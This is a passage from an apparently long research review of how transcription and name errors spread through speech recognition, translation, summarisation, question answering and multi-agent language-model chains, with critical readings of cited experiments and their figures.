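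Only three of the twelve examples contain another name: "Baffin" and "Brazil" for Bradford, and "Khartoum" for Khalsa Panth. The researchers judged that the "Baffin" sentence, which mentioned a "Baffin accent", did not make sense. They chose the examples to illustrate the range of errors, so three in twelve is not an error rate. Still, the examples fit the argument by Szymański's team that recognition errors tend to break a sentence's grammar.

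The parliamentary and conversational results can't be averaged into one estimate. The parliamentary results come from an older recogniser, formal speeches and names of people, while the conversational results come from a newer recogniser, casual talk and mostly place names and religious terms. The type of name may matter a great deal, because thousands of surnames could follow "Mr", while "Eccleshill" can appear in sentences where many other words would fit. Harrington's team judged whether every substitution made sense in context, but published the proportions only for all words together. Breaking these judgements down by type of word would give the missing figure for a current recogniser, though only a rough one because it would be based on about 60 errors.

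### Translation

Machine translation makes different mistakes with names because it receives them already spelt out. When Gaido and colleagues gave their 2021 translation system transcripts written by people, it translated 79–84% of entities correctly. Person names usually only needed copying, but place names were harder to translate than to recognise in speech, since many differ between languages. A few surnames were mistranslated because they are also ordinary words. For example, the cascade translated the surname Parish into Italian as "Parrocchia", meaning a church parish.

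The same study provides real data for testing the multiplication rule for chains. Under this rule, the share of entities in each language that stay correct through both stages should be about the recogniser's accuracy times the translator's accuracy on perfect transcripts.

| Translation into | Recogniser | Translator | Product | Measured for the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 83.5% | 70.6% | 70.9% |
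| French | 84.5% | 78.8% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Italian | 84.3% | 80.2% | 67.6% | 66.9% |

The predictions are all within a percentage point of the results, which suggests that the translation system corrected few of the recogniser's mistakes. For example, it could not recover "Lamfalussy" from the transcript "blunt Hallucy". The agreement could be partly luck, however. If the same rare names were hard for both stages, more entities should have survived than the product predicts, but extra translation errors caused by bad transcripts could have offset this. The figures also include dates and numbers, so they don't show that the rule holds for person names alone.

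In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) ran 21 newer speech translation systems on the same parliamentary speeches. Most of them got between 60% and 70% of entities right, and the weakest got a little over 40%. The older systems had scored 61–69% under the same case-sensitive scoring, so accuracy seems to have improved little in four years.

That conclusion would be too pessimistic. The older systems were trained on recordings or translations of the European Parliament, while the newer ones were general-purpose models used without further training. The newer models all had fewer than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so the test left out the largest commercial systems. The scoring also counts a name as correct only if it matches the form in the reference translation. Even with perfect transcripts, the 2021 translation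 system scored only 76–81% on this measure, and some of the names marked wrong may have been acceptable alternatives.

Text translation looks much worse when researchers choose names that a system cannot copy. For *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Conia, Li and colleagues (2025) organised a competition to translate about 50,000 English questions into ten languages. Each question mentioned an entity such as a book, film, landmark or person. The organisers chose entities whose English names, even when translated word for word, shared less than half their characters with the established names in French, German, Italian and Spanish. At least three native speakers translated each question and listed the acceptable names.

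The best system that had to identify the entities itself translated 77.1% of the names correctly. Gemini, used without examples or extra training, translated 33.6% correctly. When the organisers identified the entities, which allowed systems to look up the official names, the best result rose to 89.1%. In some of the remaining errors, systems translated the original name word for word instead of using the one they had looked up. In others, they failed to fit the name into the grammar of the sentence.

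Errors like these can be fluent. Conia's team give the example of *Il giovane Holden*, the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye*. A literal translation produces "What is the plot of The Young Holden?", a well-formed question about a book that does not exist. A reader who didn't know the Italian title would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Literal translations of names don't leave the odd fragments that recognition errors often do, such as "a cool little", so a larger share of these translation errors is probably fluent.

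The usual quality scores also largely miss name errors. COMET, a widely used automatic measure, rates how close a translation is in meaning to a human one. A system from the University of Alberta scored 91.9 on COMET but translated 46.7% of the names correctly, while another system scored 91.8 and got 77.1% right. Across all the systems, those with higher COMET scores tended to translate more names correctly, but a difference of a point or less was almost useless for predicting which system would do better on names.

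The two-thirds error rate for translation systems does not necessarily apply to names in a meeting, because people made up about 11% of the entities and the selection rule excluded most names that stay the same across languages. The risk is concentrated in titles, institutions and places with established local names, which systems are more likely to translate correctly when they can look them up.

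### Summaries

There is much less evidence on names in summaries than on names in the other two stages. *OSynth*, the test of meeting assistants, comes closest. Three of its six error classes cover mix-ups of names, of numbers and dates, and of technical terms. Together, these made up about two-thirds of the disagreements that the researchers extracted between an OpenAI system's transcripts and the correct text. That share is far higher than the 3–5% of wrong words that were names in the dictation study, but it also includes numbers and jargon, which are common in workplace meetings. It describes the transcripts a summariser would receive, so it isn't an error rate for summaries.

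Entity error rate works badly for summaries because it counts every missing name as an error. Suppose a meeting mentions 40 people, places and products, and its summary mentions five, one of them wrong. The entity error rate is 36 out of 40, or 90%, even though a summary is supposed to leave out most names. A more useful measure is the share of names in the summary that are wrong, which here is one in five.

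That share would on average match the share of wrong names in the transcript if a summariser copied names faithfully and chose which ones to keep at random. In practice, it tends to keep the names of people who made decisions or have to act on them. Those names may come up more often in the meeting, which gives the recogniser more chances to get them right, but an error in one of them also does more harm. The invented name in the *OSynth* case was that of the person responsible for a task.

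Existing taxonomies of summary errors mostly cover mistakes that the summariser makes rather than those it inherits from the speech recogniser. The DIAL-SUMMER categories for wrong links and swapped speakers, for example, cover real names attached to the wrong facts. Raters can find these errors, as well as names the summariser made up, by checking the summary against the transcript. This check misses names that the recogniser got wrong, because the same wrong names appear in the transcript. "O'Leary approved the transfer to Kansas" would pass with no errors, so a summariser can score perfectly on names even when the names in its summaries are wrong. To count inherited errors as well, raters would have to compare each name with the recording.

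## Experiments on speech passed to translation, summary and question answering

Researchers can test how inherited errors affect a system by giving it the same material twice, once in the speaker's exact words and once as a recogniser transcribed it. Any difference between the outputs then comes mostly from recognition errors. Several teams have run such tests, usually on all kinds of errors and not only those in names.

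### Repairing one kind of word at a time

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, also examined which transcription errors harm performance on downstream tasks. They converted correct transcripts of meetings, court cases and interviews into synthetic speech, then added echo and increasingly loud office noise. A small version of Whisper transcribed the recordings, with word error rates reaching about 90% on the noisiest.

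Next, the team used the correct text to fix only the names, only the nouns or only the verbs in the transcripts, leaving every other error in place. Four language models summarized each version. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, then compared the summaries two at a time and picked the better one in each pair.

Fixing more words tends to help more, so a fair comparison has to allow for the amount of repair. The researchers did this with a cleaning-effectiveness score. At each noise level they calculated

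$$e=\frac{g}{\sqrt{\Delta w}},$$

where $g$ is the gain in the task score, as a share of the score on a correct transcript, and $\Delta w$ is the fall in word error rate that the repair produced. They then averaged $e$ over the noise levels. Suppose that fixing the names cuts the word error rate from 30% to 26% and improves the summaries by 10%. The score is $0.10/\sqrt{0.04}=0.50$. If fixing all content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) cuts the rate from 30% to 5% and improves the summaries by 24%, the score is $0.24/\sqrt{0.25}=0.48$. The larger repair gives better summaries, but the names give a better return on each correction.

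GPT-4o-mini's actual results followed this pattern, with 0.499 for names and 0.479 for content words. The other models differed a good deal.

| Words repaired | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.537 | 1.346 | 0.193 | 0.499 |
| Nouns | 0.459 | 0.804 | 0.384 | 0.305 |
| All content words | 0.322 | 0.581 | 0.357 | 0.479 |
| Verbs | 0.229 | 0.702 | 0.145 | 0.073 |

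A lead of 0.02 is too small to mean much. Repairing names was clearly best for Mistral and Llama 3, but for Llama 3.1 it ranked fifth of the seven kinds of repair the team tried. The evidence for repairing names is stronger in question answering, where it gave the best return for all four models.

Shapira and colleagues found that summaries did not get significantly worse until the word error rate reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% depending on the model. Wrong names barely affect the word error rate, so a transcript below the threshold may still contain them.

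The experiment measures the overall benefit of correcting names. It does not isolate the harm done by plausible wrong names, because the repairs also fixed misspelt, garbled and missing ones. A judge picking the better of two summaries may also overlook a single wrong name in an otherwise good summary.

### Questions with errors in them

Harm is easier to measure in question answering, because each question has a known right answer. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested systems that search a collection of documents and give the passages they find to a language model, which writes the answer. The questions, such as which of two films had the director who was born earlier, needed facts from more than one document. A speech synthesiser read 3,000 of them in four English accents, and Whisper transcribed the recordings.

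The simplest system searched once. A second system read its first results and wrote new queries, for up to three rounds. A third followed links in a graph of the people, places and things in the documents, and a fourth combined these two methods. The table gives results for one of the three question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the Nigerian accent, which produced the most recognition errors. The scores measure word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

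| System | Correct text | Transcribed speech | Loss | Loss as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 0.468 | 0.331 | 0.137 | 29% |
| Repeated searches | 0.516 | 0.339 | 0.177 | 34% |
| Entity graph | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.162 | 28% |
| Both | 0.645 | 0.450 | 0.195 | 30% |

Bao's results show that better retrieval does not protect against misheard questions. The combined system lost 36–67% more than the single search across the three question sets, and Bao concludes that richer retrieval amplifies recognition errors. That overstates the effect, because much of the extra loss arises from the combined system's higher scores on correct text. As a share of each system's score on correct text, the loss rose from 29% with the single search to 30% with the combined system on this set, from 17% to 19% on another and from 15% to 19% on the third. With faulty transcripts, the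 combined system still gave the best answers on two of the three sets, and on the other it scored 0.588, just behind the entity graph's 0.595.

One of Bao's examples comes close to a fluent entity substitution. Whisper transcribed the film title *Hanuman Patal Vijay* as "Honourable Peter Vijay", which reads like a person's name, though a careful reader might wonder why a person appears in a question about films. The graph system got a partly correct answer because the transcript kept "Vijay". When the system could also rewrite its queries, it searched for "Honourable Peter Vijay", lost the clue from "Vijay" and answered wrongly.

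In a test on a different question set, one extra round of searching slightly reduced the single-search system's loss, from 0.104 to 0.096, because the first passages sometimes contained the right name. By the third round, the loss had risen to 0.115.

Bao also sorted the errors in questions that a system answered correctly from the original text but wrongly from the transcript. These figures are for the single-search system on 2WikiMultiHopQA, across the four accents. A question could fall into more than one category.

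| Error in the transcribed question | Share of newly wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Altered name | 87–94% |
| Severe garbling | 30–40% |
| Altered number or date | 4% |
| Only small grammatical words altered | 0–1% |
| Other changes | 3–7% |

Across all four systems, altered names were present in 54–82% of the newly wrong answers on the other two question sets. These shares need careful interpretation because the sorting program counted any change to a capitalised word as an altered name, even a one-letter slip such as "Patil" for "Patal". There are also no matching figures for questions the systems still answered correctly. Whisper altered 43.8% of the names in the Nigerian-accented recordings of this set. If each question had two names and errors in them were independent, about 68% of all questions would contain an altered name, which would make 94% less striking.

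Changing the recogniser gives better evidence that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. When Bao replaced Whisper with SeamlessM4T, the word error rate rose from 17.1% to 28.0%. But no system's score changed by more than 0.019, so most of the extra errors must have done little harm.

Bao used synthetic speech, but *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) used real recordings of 2,001 questions from quiz videos in Telugu, a language of southern India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question. Gemini also marked the answers from 1 to 5, and in a trial its marks agreed fairly well with human marks. When the question came from the better of two speech recognisers instead of a correct written version, the mark fell for 11.9% of questions, rose for 4.8% and stayed the same for 83.3%, although the recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong.

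In one failure, the speaker asked what causes ringworm. The recogniser misheard the word for ringworm and transcribed the question as roughly "Is Samar caused by hunting?" Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". This is almost the reverse of an entity substitution, because an ordinary word became something that looks like a name, and the resulting sentence makes little sense. But heat is a believable cause of a skin complaint, so someone who saw only the answer would not know that the model had received a nonsensical question.

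In the same study, Gemini's average mark was 3.63 from correct Telugu text. The better recogniser lowered it by 0.23 points and the better translation system by 0.58. Recognition followed by translation lowered it by 0.83, almost exactly the sum. With the weaker recogniser, the combined loss was smaller than the sum. In these figures the errors merely add up, and translation does not make recognition errors more harmful, although Akkiraju and colleagues describe the errors as compounding.

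Names seem to have come through translation comparatively well. After machine translation of correct text, Gemini did best on geography, which the team attribute to the many place names and other proper nouns in that subject. Its scores on culture questions fell from 3.76 to 2.42. The geography result fits the earlier evidence that translation systems usually reproduce the names they receive, right or wrong.

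*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that stronger and weaker language models lost similar amounts of accuracy when they worked from faulty transcripts, and that one wrong character could change a question's meaning. The researchers also warned the models about transcription errors, though a warning does not supply the missing word. Across four models, the share of exactly correct answers changed by between −3.5 and +0.6 percentage points.

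### Transcribing, translating and summarising

The experiments closest to the full chain come from BBN Technologies, an American research company. In *Cross-Lingual Conversational Speech Summarization with Large Language Models*, Nelson, Wotherspoon and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 100 telephone conversations in Spanish. Whisper transcribed them with word error rates of 25–32%. A model called NLLB then translated the transcripts into English, and several language models summarized the translations. GPT-4 wrote the reference summaries from human translations.

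The team scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference in the same order. Scores were at most 10% lower than those for summaries of the human translations. GPT-3.5's score fell from 26.1 to 23.5, and Mixtral's from 27.5 to 26.9. Nelson and colleagues suggest that either the errors rarely affected the main points or ROUGE-L did not capture the damage.

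For names, the second explanation must be at least partly right. The reference summaries had a median length of 268 words. If a summary and its reference are both that long, replacing one name with another changes the number of shared words by at most one and the score by less than 0.4 points out of 100. A summary that names the wrong person throughout would lose only a little more.

The published example shows other kinds of damage. A speaker said, in effect, "You eat all you earn", but the summary described someone who was "so poor" and possibly "comatose". Whisper also tended to insert "Gracias" as a filler, which NLLB translated as "Thank you, I'm all right", and GPT-4 then described the speaker as giving "mundane responses" that might indicate detachment. The reference summary mentions Estela, but the summary from the faulty text refers only to the speaker's "family", omitting her name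 without substituting a wrong one.

A later BBN study, *SAUCE*, suggests that this loss of detail is common. It measured the coverage and faithfulness of summaries of calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. Coverage is the share of a conversation's most important facts that appear in the summary. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. When the input contained both recognition and translation errors, coverage fell by nearly half, but faithfulness stayed above 90%. The researchers found that GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries in response to the poor text.

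Vague wording gives some protection against wrong names, since a sentence like "A manager approved a transfer" names no one. But it also leaves out what the reader most needs to know, and answers may be less vague when a user asks for names and actions.

The faithfulness scores are weak evidence that the remaining details were right. In a separate test on conversations labelled by people, the fact-checking software accepted about 60% of the statements marked as unsupported. Some of the labels were doubtful, but many of the software's mistakes were about who had done what. For example, when speaker A said that "he" acted in the television series *Murphy Brown*, the software accepted the claim that A acted in it. It could therefore also miss a wrong name.

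Later stages of a pipeline can copy, create or correct errors in specific terms. *AI_LectureNote* (2026) examined notes made from Korean medical lectures that contain many English terms. In one case, "tissue edema", a swelling, became "tissue adenoma", a benign tumour, and the error remained in the notes. Later processing also added the drug ibuprofen to a discussion that had not mentioned it. But in a lecture on anthrax, it corrected "Annihilation" to "Inhalation". These are chosen examples, mostly of medical vocabulary, so they do not show how often each outcome occurs.

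*VoxSumm* compared its chain of a recogniser and two instances of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a direct system. Both turned recordings of English news stories into summaries in 24 languages. The chain summarised before translating, while in the direct system Gemini took the recording as input and produced the summary and its translation in one response. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a professionally written summary, the direct system averaged 0.691 and the chain 0.688, with the direct system scoring higher in 19 of the 24 languages. The direct system had a clearer lead on xCOMET, a measure of translation quality, with 0.302 against 0.244.

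The chain also used a different recogniser and different instructions, so the comparison can't establish the researchers' explanation that errors passing down the chain caused the difference. Gemini's direct score was 0.691 without worked examples and 0.727 with five. The chain had none, so 0.691 is the fairer figure to compare. All the recordings were synthetic readings of written news, which are probably easier to transcribe than a meeting.

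### What these experiments count

None of these studies reports how often a fluent wrong name in a transcript reaches the final text. Some measure something close to it, and others give only overall scores.

| Study | What followed the transcript | Information about names |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Summaries, answers | Benefit of repairing names, whatever the type of error |
| Bao | Searches, answers | Share of newly wrong answers with an altered name, misspellings included |
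| Akkiraju and colleagues | Translations, answers | Overall scores, with examples |
| *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* | Answers | Overall scores |
| Nelson and colleagues | Translations, summaries | Overall scores, with an example |
| *SAUCE* | Translations, summaries | Missing and unsupported facts, with names not counted separately |
| *VoxSumm* | Summaries, translations | Number of names in the summaries, but not whether they were right |

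In *VoxSumm*, the models Gemini and Qwen3-Omni, when given no worked examples, put more names into their English summaries than the professional writers did. The higher count could mean more information or more mistakes.

A better experiment would track each wrong name in a set of transcripts and record whether the translator and the summariser copied it, dropped it, corrected it or replaced it with another. It would also record which surviving errors a reader could spot. Overall scores can't show this, because a summary that drops a wrong name may score almost the same as one that repeats it.

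### Do direct systems avoid the problem?

A direct system doesn't use an intermediate transcript, so transcript errors can't carry over into its output. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, considered this an advantage but found that direct models needed more training data. These models needed recordings paired with translations, and the largest such collections then held about 200 hours of speech, compared with about 2,000 hours for recordings paired with transcripts.

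Their solution lay between the two designs. The model still worked out a transcript, but its translation component received a numerical summary of the audio behind each chosen word instead of the word itself. In the earlier example, that component would receive information about the sound of "Kaunas" even if the model had written "Kansas". This version outperformed both the direct model and a two-stage model that passed on more of the recogniser's own decisions.

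Newer speech models start from language models already trained on huge amounts of text, which eases the shortage of data. Papi and colleagues found cascades the most reliable overall, although the most recent direct models matched or beat them in some conditions. For names in the European Parliament recordings, the choice of language model mattered more than whether the system was direct or a cascade.

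Varab and Hardmeier (2024), in *With Good MT There is No Need For End-to-End*, also defended the pipeline, using news articles in 39 languages and summaries in English. Their results are more mixed than the title suggests. The stronger of their two pipelines could handle 33 of the languages and beat the best end-to-end model in 16 of them. On a word-overlap score, it got 39.3 in French to the end-to-end model's 33.2, but only 11.9 in Gujarati to the other's 29.7. The end-to-end model had the higher average, 31.9 against 29.6. The pipeline did well where translation was good.

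This study can't settle the question for speech, because its sources were written articles. The names were already spelt correctly in the input, so neither design could introduce transcription errors, and the main argument for direct systems, that they avoid those errors, did not apply.

The Telugu experiment does test it. Gemini's average mark was 3.28 when it listened to the questions directly, 3.40 when it read transcripts from the stronger recogniser and 3.09 when it read those from the weaker one. Gemini gave worse answers than it did with correct text for 21.2% of questions when listening, and for 11.9% when using the stronger recogniser's transcripts. That recogniser had some advantages, since its developers had trained it on about 900 hours of Telugu speech and the researchers had used it to help build the test.

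A direct system can also produce a wrong name. When a speaker asked Gemini for the state fruit of Telangana, which is the mango, it answered "Bathukamma", a festival in Telangana. The Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound similar, so the model apparently mistook one for the other and correctly named the state festival. There was no transcript to confirm this.

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) reports an error on spoken commands from each type of system. In the cascade, the recogniser wrote "Feet down" for "Heat down", which led to the wrong action, while the direct model interpreted the command correctly. In another case, the recogniser transcribed "rap" correctly, while the direct model identified the type of request but changed "rap" to "rock". A music genre is not a named entity, but the error has the same form, since one plausible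 value replaces another.

Other results also suggest that giving models the audio directly helps only in part. In the Korean experiment, it recovered some of the accuracy lost by using transcripts. Qwen3-Omni summarised the news stories in *VoxSumm* slightly better from the original text (0.682) than from the audio (0.666), so it lost information when processing the audio, much as a recogniser does.

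Speech models with no separate transcription stage may still work much like cascades. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) read out the words that such models' inner layers were closest to predicting and found that a literal transcript emerged there. The models also depended on this text-like information for their tasks. In most of the uses Billa considered, they behaved like expensive cascades. When background noise was as loud as the speech, the advantage they had on clean recordings reversed, by as much as 7.6%.

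If a direct model internally represents the name as "Kansas" before it starts translating, the reader gets the same error with less chance of tracing it. This may not happen, because a model's inner layers can hold information about several possible words at once, which a single transcript cannot. But no experiment here shows that direct systems make fewer fluent name errors, and the Telugu and spoken-command examples show that they make some.

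A visible transcript is useful mainly when the error looks odd there. Anyone who read "Is Samar caused by hunting?" would suspect a mistake, and a reader puzzled by the transfer to Kansas could open the transcript and find the van from Vilnius. "O'Leary" looks as natural in the transcript as in the summary, so only the recording or a staff list would expose it, though a transcript with timestamps would still show where to listen. A user of a direct system could make a transcript with a separate recogniser, but it might not match how the direct system interpreted the speech.

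## Experiments on longer chains of language models

The speech experiments end after two or three stages. Other researchers have linked language models into chains of up to several hundred steps, which give an error more chances to grow, disappear or be corrected. These chains start from written text, so they don't involve speech recognition. Few of the experiments track names, and most track facts in general, figures or answers to questions.

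### Translating the same text again and again

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They took 150 texts of 100–200 words from each of three collections: news articles, book summaries and film scripts. In one chain, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back.

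| Round | Content of the English version |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine after slabs fall off the lorry and wreck a car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | The same story, but with one slab and a damaged car |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a large rock falls off it |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it |
| 100 | A small car gets $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock |

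Every version is grammatical, although a bus receiving a fine seems odd. The number 50,000 appeared in all 100 rounds, but what it referred to changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment. A check that only looked for the original number would have passed the final version.

The researchers measured the damage by splitting each version into short statements and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which of them the original supported. The score is the share of supported statements, from 0 to 1. The average gradients of this score for the news articles, meant to show how fast it fell from round to round, were as follows.

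| Model | Via French | Via Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.004 | −0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.007 | −0.038 |
| Either model, chosen at random for each translation | −0.007 | −0.035 |

Thai did far more damage than French. These gradients cannot be the average loss per round over the whole chain, because losing 0.038 in each of 100 rounds would add up to 3.8, and the score cannot fall by more than 1. They can be used to rank the chains but not to work out how many facts survived. When every round went through both French and Thai, nearly all the loss came early. With the same two models, the score was 0.063 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100.

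Mixing models did not always make the results worse. With French, the mixed chain preserved slightly less than either Llama or Mistral alone, though the gradients barely differed. With Thai, it did better than Mistral and worse than Llama. Adding a third, slightly larger model to the chains that used both languages slowed the loss a little. How well each model handled the language probably mattered more than the mixing.

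Temperature and the prompt both made a clear difference in smaller tests on 30 news articles. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature close to zero, the French chains lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then changed little, while at a temperature of 1 they kept losing facts. Llama preserved more when the prompt included an instruction not to add, omit or change any detail.

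One of these articles reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish football associations after crowds booed their anthems. After 100 rounds at a temperature near zero, the text still reported this. At a temperature of 0.5, UEFA had become "The UEFA Football Federation" and the anthems had been "insulted". Readers would still recognise all three organisations, so in this example the chain preserved the names better than the events.

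*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar examples from GPT-4o-mini, in which a text repeatedly translated into French and back soon stopped changing or alternated between nearly identical versions. A stable text can still be inaccurate, since a chain that settles after introducing a wrong name will keep repeating it.

Repeated rewriting, like a single summary, can also remove expressions of doubt. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that as models repeatedly paraphrased medical texts, a growing share of the versions expressed more certainty than the original. The share that expressed less certainty stayed under 15% for four of the five models. Distortion was 9–20% higher when the models always chose the most probable next word, so low temperature did not help here.

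Mohamed's results are weak evidence of how much information a typical speech pipeline would lose. The models tested had only seven to nine billion parameters, and 100 rounds involved at least 200 translations, whereas a pipeline usually has one. After two rounds, or four translations, the lorry story was still nearly intact.

### Copying and reworking with newer models

A more recent model lost almost nothing when its only task was to pass information on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote work briefs containing twelve facts each, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Six agents rewrote each brief in turn, seeing only the previous version. When all six were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format tested, from free prose to structured data. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made the messages 24–53% longer, but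 any effect on accuracy was within 1.8 percentage points. With a much weaker model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, only 61–82% of the facts survived.

Models do worse when they have to reorganise a text. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields of work and then reverse each edit. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back into one. A perfect model would restore the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the documents from the best three models scored 81% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73% (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 72% (GPT 5.4) for similarity to the original. The average for all 19 models was about 50%.

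Zeng argues that large losses come from weak models or from stages that transform the content, not from passing text along in itself. Laban's results fit that explanation, but Laban's documents were also much longer than Zeng's briefs and came with irrelevant files that could distract the model. In a speech pipeline, translation is closer to Zeng's task and summarisation is closer to Laban's.

The damage in Laban's chains was also uneven. Many round trips caused almost no damage, and at least 80% of the total loss came from those that lowered the score by 10 points or more. A short test can therefore be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after the first round trip but finished at 48% and 64% respectively. Losses also did not compound at a constant rate. If every round trip had reduced GPT 5.4's score by the same proportion as the first, it would have ended at 56% instead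 of 72%.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but altered it. Someone who reads only the final ledger may not notice either a missing payment or an altered one, but the altered payment gives them false information. Laban and colleagues did not count names separately, so their results do not show how many of the alterations were entity substitutions. Newer models probably do less damage, since scores in the GPT family rose from 15% to 72% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

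### Planting a wrong name

Zeng also ran the experiment closest to a fluent entity substitution. After the third agent in a chain rewrote the brief, a program replaced one person's name with another plausible name, for example changing "Felix Okafor" to "Hassan Petrov". Three more agents then rewrote the altered brief, and three others rewrote an unaltered copy for comparison.

The agents passed on the wrong name about as reliably as the right one. The wrong name survived to the end of 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, while the right name survived in 86–100% of the unaltered copies. When a stronger model read the final briefs and answered a question about the person's role, it gave the wrong name 76–86% of the time.

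The false name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts, although in free prose the test could not rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points. However, Zeng chose a fact that nothing else in the brief depended on. If the name had determined who should approve a budget, for example, the error might have spread to other facts.

These agents were copies of the weak Qwen model, but a better model could not have corrected the name either, because nothing in the brief pointed to the right name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved nearly all the facts it received, so it would presumably have preserved "Hassan Petrov" too. Zeng's experiment did not measure how often a strong model would use clues like the van from Vilnius.

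### How a false fact becomes a story

A name is easy to search for if agents only copy it, but agents that also calculate, interpret and write can turn one false fact into several new claims. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into a short report, and a Reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's text.

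In the paper's main example, the Researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the figure to calculate an 8.3% increase. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruption. The Reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves it. Correcting only the original figure at this point would leave the percentage and the explanation wrong.

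A substituted name can lead to false claims in the same way. An agent analysing the transfer to Kansas might write that the company is moving equipment to the United States, and the next agent might mention the company's American expansion. Changing "Kansas" back to "Kaunas" would not remove the claim about expansion. If the final report mentioned only the expansion, a search for "Kansas" would miss the error.

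To measure how detection changed along the chain, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions. They changed amounts of money by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. At each stage, GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings. Separately, a program compared the figures in the text with the correct ones.

| Output checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by either |
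|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that each transformation makes errors harder to detect. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every percentage is a share of all 346 planted figures, including any the agents had already dropped. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. If the same share remained here, and GPT-4o flagged only figures still present, it caught about 84% of them, a higher rate than at the first stage. Either assumption may be wrong. GPT-4o could, for example, have flagged a conclusion based on a dropped figure. But dropped figures could still account for much of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9%.

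A figure can distort a report even if it no longer appears there. The report might omit the $71.2 billion but keep the claim that costs are rising. Counting the surviving figures would make this look like an improvement, so the study's measurements largely miss the process its example describes.

Singh and Pawar had four more models look for the false figures at the first stage. Detection across all the models ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. It also depended on the type of figure, as the four additional models caught 71–98% of the false percentages but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high may look absurd, but $71.2 billion is a believable cost for Boeing, and a plausible wrong name is more like the dollar amount.

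### Checks at every handoff

In their last experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, the second had a check after the last agent, and the third had a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was a program that compared figures with reference values. At the handoffs, it marked false figures and gave the next agent the correct ones.

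| Version | False figures still in the final report | Reports with no planted errors left | Consistency score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| Check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| Check at every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because the check at the end could only flag errors in the finished report. It could not correct them, so it could not reduce the number of false figures. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% might come from running the same pipeline twice. The experiment does show that checking for errors and correcting them works much better than leaving them in place.

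A fair test of timing would give the final check the same ability to correct errors as the early checks. It could then replace false figures still in the text, but it would have more trouble correcting percentages and explanations derived from them. Early checks may well be better for that reason, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

The first check flagged 75.4% of the planted figures, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. The published margins of error fit a total of 346 for all three checks, so the third flagged 37 figures. Only about 85 false figures were still in the text it examined, so it flagged more than two in five of the errors it could have found. Singh and Pawar take the third result to mean that 89.3% of errors escape once they are part of a narrative, but that percentage includes errors that were no longer in the text.

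This undermines the paper's formula for predicting survival, which multiplies the three escape rates:

$$0.246\times0.483\times0.893\approx0.106.$$

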